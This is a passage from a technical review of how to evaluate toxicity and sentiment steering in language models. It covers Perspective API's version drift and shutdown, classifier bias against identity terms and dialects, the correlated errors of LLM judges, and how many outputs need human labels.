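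Comparisons between steering methods changed too. The paper on UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, took its competitors' outputs and scores from the DExperts experiment. When the same UDDIA outputs were rescored a few months after publication, their expected maximum toxicity had fallen from 0.332 to 0.236. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored every method with one version of Perspective, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than in the original comparison, and further training on non-toxic text looked better.

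Rescoring only the outputs causes another problem. Researchers usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the original prompt labels from 2020. Many of the "toxic" prompts no longer count as toxic under the newer version of the classifier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' toxicity figures rose, especially for toxic prompts. Combining old prompt labels with new output scores therefore makes models look safer than using either version for both, at least for the models in this test.

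### After Perspective

According to its closure notice, Perspective API will shut down on 31 December 2026, partly because of lower demand for a standalone tool, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to score new text with it or recheck old results. Anyone who develops a steering method in 2027 will have to use another classifier to score both their own method's outputs and those of competing methods. Pozzobon and colleagues had already recommended rescoring competing methods' outputs instead of copying figures from earlier papers, but this works only if researchers publish the outputs.

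Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on 77 datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts* and *HateCheck*, and published an archive of its scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive contains the date of each query and an identifier for finding the text in its original dataset, but not the text itself. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. They could also train a replacement to imitate the archived scores, but it would learn Perspective's errors as well. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison.

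They also propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version of the tool, and a record of the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
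| Languages | Separate tests and results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no single company controls, kept separate from the models it evaluates |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and annotation rules that outsiders can inspect |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity developed with the affected communities, with a record of their disagreements |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and corrections |
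| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that one withdrawal can't end the service |

The independence requirement would rule out using one tool both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. But tools from separate organisations can still share errors. Detoxify, for example, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, and the classifier in the SConE and LiSeCo experiments was also trained on Jigsaw data. Steering with one and evaluating with the other would be better than using the same classifier twice, but many of their training labels would be the same.

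A fixed, downloadable classifier at least avoids silent updates, because other researchers can repeat the evaluation years later with the same weights. OpenAI's free moderation service doesn't offer this, because its users call the latest model by a general name and OpenAI can change the model behind that name.

Hartmann and colleagues think the main obstacles to a successor to Perspective are organisational. They point to Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that Meta handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, as an example of how a company can pass on a research tool instead of closing it. But they haven't estimated what a successor would cost, and they know of no lasting way to fund one. For new evaluations in the meantime, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

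## Checking a steered model with other classifiers and human raters

A second classifier can catch some of the first classifier's errors that steering exploits, and people can catch errors that both classifiers share. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used both checks on the same outputs in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Their testing method is still useful, although the language models they tested are long obsolete.

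### A study with two classifiers and 49 raters

The team, at DeepMind, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, the collection of web pages that Google had cleaned with a blocklist. They then tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
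- **Filtering during decoding.** The program drew up to four continuations and returned the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score.
- **PPLM**, the method that shifts the model's hidden state with a classifier's gradient.

"Steering Language Models with Keyword Filters and Semantic Classifiers" uses BERT for the decoding filter so that the outputs can be evaluated with a different classifier, Perspective. The two classifiers aren't fully independent, though, because BERT was trained on Civil Comments, whose labels come from Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective. The training-data filter used Perspective itself, so Perspective scores are a circular test of that filter.

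The table gives Perspective's verdict on the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark, as the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Decoding filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 |

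PPLM had a moderate effect here, though it had looked strong in one earlier experiment and useless in another. The combined filters left almost no room for improvement on non-toxic prompts, at least as measured by Perspective.

For the human ratings, Welbl and colleagues generated texts of up to 100 tokens and cut each one at its last complete sentence. The benchmark's standard length of 20 tokens often gave raters too little context, and a cut in the middle of a word could leave a fragment that looked like a swearword. They selected 300 texts for each method. Because a random sample would have contained very few texts with high Perspective scores, they drew 35% from scores below 0.25, 35% from 0.25 to 0.5, 15% from 0.5 to 0.75, and 15% from above 0.75. They later weighted the ratings to correct for this uneven sampling.

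At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unsure. They judged only the continuation, but took the prompt into account. For example, "nice houses" counts as toxic after "Poor people don't deserve to live in", but "squalor" doesn't.

The raters confirmed that the methods worked. Average human-rated toxicity fell along with the average Perspective score, and the two measures ranked the methods in nearly the same order. The raters also found the filtered texts about as grammatical and comprehensible as the originals. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. (On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.)

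### The remaining high scores were mostly false alarms

After strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to human raters. The published examples include a passage about salmon production (0.90), a review of an India pale ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95).

The falling base rate of toxic text could explain much of this. Suppose Perspective scores half of all toxic texts and 0.2% of harmless ones above 0.75. If 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 7% of the high scores are false alarms. If steering reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, false alarms make up 80% of the high scores, even though Perspective's error rates have not changed. Steering can raise this proportion further, because it removes the texts that both classifiers label toxic and leaves those on which they disagree.

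Many of the false alarms involved identity terms. Among texts that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" was 4.1% for the unfiltered model and 30.2% for the model with the strictest training-data filter. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Because the filtered model had far fewer flagged texts, these higher shares don't mean that it wrote more about gay people or Muslims. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts and judged 32% to be harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

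Lowering the score further might therefore remove a lot of harmless writing about gay people along with the remaining abuse. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would still judge lower-scoring text to be less toxic.

An evaluator that doesn't share the steering classifier's errors can still make many of its own. For texts from the decoding filter, Perspective's scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the human ratings, compared with 0.62 for BERT, which had done the filtering. For texts from the unfiltered model, the correlations were 0.49 for Perspective and 0.59 for BERT. The comparison is somewhat biased against Perspective, because the sample deliberately included many texts with high Perspective scores and therefore many of its false alarms.

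### Topics and dialects that filtering removes

Filtering can also reduce a model's coverage, meaning its ability to write about certain groups or in certain dialects. Filtering training data causes this loss in a different way than filtering during decoding.

To measure the effect of filtering out documents before training, Welbl and colleagues calculated each model's loss on existing texts. The loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The strictest filter raised the loss on ordinary web pages to roughly that of an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. The loss rose by 0.17 on the pages that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.9 on those it scored as most toxic.

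Filtering also raised the loss on harmless text. On sentences from Wikipedia, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for actresses (3.414) as for actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. It also raised the loss more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans. The loss rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77), probably because so little of C4 is in that dialect.

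Filtering during decoding leaves the model's knowledge intact, but texts that the filter wrongly rejects become rarer in the output. If the classifier overrates the toxicity of a dialect, users will see less of that dialect.

Welbl and colleagues also had the models continue tweets in each dialect. According to Perspective, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 72% of the prompts in African American English and 59% of those in white-aligned English. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters saw no such gap between the dialects, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 for the unfiltered model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one.

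The raters' result is less certain than it looks because each average comes from only 100 texts. For the unfiltered model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.10. The Perspective figures also measure something different, since they depend on the worst of 25 continuations, while the ratings are averages. Still, a researcher with only Perspective's scores might well have claimed that the model responds more toxically to one dialect, and the ratings don't support that claim.

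### Why average loss can hide a missing topic

The loss on existing text is a poor test for a decoding filter, because even an extremely biased filter hardly changes it. Suppose the filter accepts each text $y$ with probability $c(y)$, which is never lower than some minimum $\varepsilon$, and draws again after a rejection. The filtered distribution is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,c(y)}{Z} \;\ge\; \varepsilon\, p(y)$$

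where $Z$ is the average acceptance probability. The inequality holds because $c(y)$ is at least $\varepsilon$ and $Z$ is at most 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln q(y) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(y) \;-\; \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

The filter can therefore raise the loss per token by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and texts of 20 tokens, this limit is about 0.07. For comparison, the unfiltered models with 1.4 billion and 417 million parameters differed in loss per token by 0.25 on web pages.

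Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs mention women, and that a badly biased classifier accepts those outputs with probability 0.25 and always accepts the rest. After filtering, 5.9% of the outputs mention women, a drop of about 70%, but no text's loss has risen by more than 0.07 per token.

Longer texts make the problem worse, because the filter accepts or rejects each document only once, while the loss averages the effect over all its tokens. Even a filter that accepts a text about women only once in 100 million draws could add at most 0.04 to the loss for documents of 500 tokens.

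Welbl and colleagues see the same risk in other methods. If a new model learned perfectly from a filtered model's outputs, it would have the same small change in loss and the same missing topics. So a small gap in loss between groups doesn't show that the outputs are balanced, though a large gap is evidence of bias. A better test for a decoding filter is to generate text with and without it and count how often each group, topic or dialect appears.

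### Sentiment under three classifiers

Kumar and colleagues, who developed the gradient method MuCoLA, used three classifiers to check its results on sentiment. Each method had to continue 15 short prompts in a positive tone, 20 times per prompt. The steering models came in two versions. One had learned from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and the other from Yelp reviews, which cover a wider range of subjects. The evaluators differed in the same way:

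- The film evaluator was DistilBERT, trained on SST-2.
- The Yelp evaluator was BERT, trained on Yelp reviews.
- The broad evaluator was SieBERT, trained on 15 sentiment datasets.

MuCoLA's steering classifiers were RoBERTa networks, so no evaluator was identical to any of them, but the first two evaluators each shared training data with one steering classifier. The table gives the percentage of 20-token outputs that each evaluator classified as positive, and the perplexity.

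| Method and its training data | Film evaluator | Yelp evaluator | Broad evaluator | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' unsteered GPT-2 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 | 38.6 |
| GeDi, SST-2 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 268.7 |
| GeDi, Yelp | 84.0 | 95.7 | 91.0 | 208.3 |
| DExperts, SST-2 | 91.2 | 83.4 | 95.4 | 55.4 |
| DExperts, Yelp | 81.1 | 85.8 | 92.5 | 95.9 |
| MuCoLA, SST-2 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 27.9 |
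| MuCoLA, Yelp | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 32.2 |
| MuCoLA, both | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 28.9 |

Methods tended to score higher with the evaluator that shared their training data. DExperts trained on film reviews scored 7.8 points higher with the film evaluator than with the Yelp evaluator, and the version trained on Yelp scored 4.7 points higher with the Yelp evaluator. The average of these two gains, about 6 points, roughly measures how much DExperts benefits from sharing data with its evaluator. The same calculation gives about 7 points for GeDi and 4 for MuCoLA.

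These gains are small next to the total improvement of 30 to 50 points, so the steering did more than exploit one evaluator. But they are large enough to change a ranking. DExperts trained on SST-2 beat GeDi trained on Yelp by 7 points with the film evaluator but lost by 12 with the Yelp evaluator.

The last version of MuCoLA steered with both classifiers at once, so only the broad evaluator is largely independent of the steering. Kumar and colleagues consider it the most reliable of the three because it had the most training data. It also labeled the most unsteered texts positive (61%), so its 96.0% for the steered texts is a smaller improvement than the other evaluators' lower scores.

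GeDi shows the limits of adding more sentiment classifiers. All three labeled at least 96% of its SST-2 outputs positive, but its perplexity was seven times that of unsteered GPT-2. A separate grammar classifier accepted only 54% of the outputs, compared with 79% without steering. The sentiment labels may all have been correct, because a garbled sentence can still be positive, but they don't measure whether the text is readable.

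A small human test compared MuCoLA with DExperts on 30 pairs of outputs, with three judgements per pair. Raters found MuCoLA's text more positive in 21 judgements (23%) and DExperts' text more positive in 15 (17%), and rated the rest as ties. These numbers are too small to show which method was better.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now evaluate outputs by giving a general-purpose language model a definition and asking it for a rating.

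On ordinary text, current LLM judges come close to human ratings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had people rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. They tested ten recent models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with different prompts and rating scales. Averaged over all the sentences, the judges' toxicity ratings were off by 0.16 points. The toxicity classifiers Perspective and Detoxify gave ratings that were too low by 0.82 and 1.03 points.

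Part of that difference probably arises because the researchers stretched Perspective's score onto a seven-point scale, which treats a probability as a measure of severity. Comparing how well each tool ranks the sentences would have been fairer. The sentences may also be easier to judge than outputs that a steering method has selected for their high scores, because another language model, Grok 4.1, wrote them with instructions to vary the toxicity.

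The set-up of the judge matters more for toxicity than for sentiment. A detailed prompt with examples reduced the average error on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of the middle of the scale. Finer scales, such as 0 to 100, worked slightly better than coarse ones. The choice of model made the largest difference, and no model was best in every case. If a researcher changes the judge or its prompt between two experiments, the scores may therefore differ because of that change. Hartmann and colleagues want anyone who uses a language model to detect toxicity to publish its settings and system prompt.

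Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of studies using a language-model judge explicitly validated it against human judgments.

### Whether different judges share errors

Like combined classifiers, several judges add less if they make the same mistakes, and recent evidence suggests that they often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a four-option multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model judging others overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from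 the judge's own developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges that choose the better of two answers. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate on general questions, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety dataset, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation 0.60. The three of them were then worth only 1.4 independent judges.

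Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the best judges will appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the small models. This result is less reassuring for the strongest models, which make so few real errors that a few wrong labels could account for many of the errors they appear to share.

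Combining frontier and small models produced more independent evidence. On the general questions, the frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors. On the safety data, adding five small models to six frontier models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On the general questions, though, GPT, Claude and Grok did slightly better alone than as part of the mixed group.

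Judges that work differently can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a model that only assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers and writes no text, with ordinary language-model judges on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. When Jev was confident and wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For Decider, a similar model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%, but Decider differs less from the other judges because its developers built it from a Qwen language model.

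Again, "wrong" means different from the human label. Most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention. Even if that explains the difference, the judges still agree with each other and not with the people, which is a problem for an operator who wants to know what people think of a text.

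The gap can be very wide on subjects close to toxicity. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, asked 12 open models to compare replies to hateful posts. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. When the models judged which reply was more coherent, two of them reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the human experts. These models are one or two generations old, and newer ones might do better. The experts also gave nearly all the replies one of the two lowest coherence scores, so the scores do little to distinguish between them.

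Correcting for chance is especially important in safety tests, where most texts are acceptable. If two judges each flag 2% of texts at random, they agree on 96% of them but have a kappa of zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a case in which judges agreed 90% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.19.

None of these experiments tested judges on text that a classifier had steered. A language model judge may well have different weaknesses from a small toxicity classifier, which would make it a useful second check. An operator can test this by running the judge on texts that the steering classifier passed but people marked as abusive. If the judge misses 20% of abusive texts in general but 70% of these, it and the classifier share many errors.

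### Setting up a check

The evaluation should start from the written definition that the operator used to choose the steering classifier. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters Perspective's instructions with small changes, and found that raters still didn't know whether to count many cases as toxic, including sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes, quoted abuse, sexual health advice and rudeness towards Nazis. If the operator decides such cases in advance, they also can't decide them later in whatever way favours the method.

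The automatic evaluator should differ from the steering classifier in training data and design. If the steering classifier was trained on Jigsaw's comments, a language model given a written policy is a better evaluator than another network trained on the same comments. The operator should keep the evaluator's version and prompt fixed, and score the steered and unsteered outputs on the same day with the same settings.

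People should then label a sample without knowing which method wrote each text or how any classifier scored it. Mixing steered and unsteered texts in random order keeps raters from becoming more lenient or stricter with one method. Rating each text separately is better than comparing texts in pairs for estimating how often a model produces abusive text. If both texts in a pair are harmless, raters may still pick one as slightly worse, so a method can win many comparisons without preventing any abuse.

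Rating toxic text can be unpleasant. Of the raters surveyed by Welbl and colleagues, 62% said that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. The team had limited the share of texts with Perspective scores above 0.5 to 30%, and the raters could stop or switch to other work.

### How many texts to label

If the operator draws texts at random and people find no violations in $n$ of them, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is the value of $r$ that solves

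$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

For $n = 300$, this gives $r \approx 1\%$. In general, $r$ is approximately $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no violations. One violation in 300 raises the upper limit to 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the raters notice every violation and that the texts are independent, so one output from each of 300 prompts gives stronger evidence than 10 outputs from each of 30 prompts.

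A random sample of this size will contain few texts with high scores, so it says little about the evaluator's false alarms. Sampling from every part of the score range, as Welbl and colleagues did, solves that problem. The operator then has to reweight the results:

$$\hat r = \sum_b W_b\, \hat r_b$$

$W_b$ is the share of all outputs with scores in band $b$, and $\hat r_b$ is the share of the labelled texts in that band that people marked as violations. In this invented example, the 300 texts follow the same split as in the study:

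| Score band | Share of all outputs | Texts labelled | Violations found | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 96% | 105 | 1 | 0.91% |
| 0.25–0.5 | 3% | 105 | 10 | 0.29% |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.8% | 45 | 15 | 0.27% |
| 0.75–1 | 0.2% | 45 | 20 | 0.09% |

People marked 46 of the 300 texts, or 15%, but the estimated rate for the model is only about 1.6%. More than half of that estimate comes from a single text in the lowest band. The estimate would have been 0.65% if the raters had found none there, and 2.5% if they had found two. A steered model's undetected violations are in the lowest band, so an operator who wants a reliable overall rate should put most of the labels there, with enough in the high bands to show how many alarms are false.

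Combining human labels with an automatic evaluator can give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. Suppose the evaluator flags 1.0% of 10,000 outputs. People label a random 500 of the 10,000 and mark 8 as violations, while the evaluator flags 5 of the same 500. Adding the difference of 3 in 500 to the evaluator's rate gives an estimate of 1.6%. This correction removes the evaluator's average bias even if the evaluator shares errors with the steering classifier, though with so few violations the margin of error is still wide. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. They advise treating each text, rather than each vote, as one observation. When they treated ten judges' votes on 100 pairs of answers as 1,000 independent observations, up to 28% of their comparisons appeared statistically significant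 only because of the extra votes.

### Fluency, diversity and subgroups

Raters can also use the same labelled texts to check whether the steered prose is still good, by marking whether each text is grammatical, makes sense and fits the prompt. This would have immediately revealed the problems in GeDi's sentiment outputs. Unusually high or low perplexity is another warning sign. In the sentiment test, FUDGE's texts had a perplexity of 10.3, far below the unsteered 38.6, and a smaller share of distinct words.

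A simple measure of diversity is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of two-word sequences. The operator should calculate it across many outputs for the same prompt as well as within each text, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same polite answer can still be fluent and never repeat itself within a reply.

To check subgroups, the operator needs some prompts that mention different groups and others that use different dialects or languages. For each kind, the operator can compare how often the filter rejects an output, how often people find a violation, and how often the group still appears in the finished text. Speakers of a dialect should label the texts in that dialect. Small samples can hide large differences here too. Reliably telling a violation rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 labelled texts per group, more than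 four times as many as Welbl and colleagues had for each dialect.
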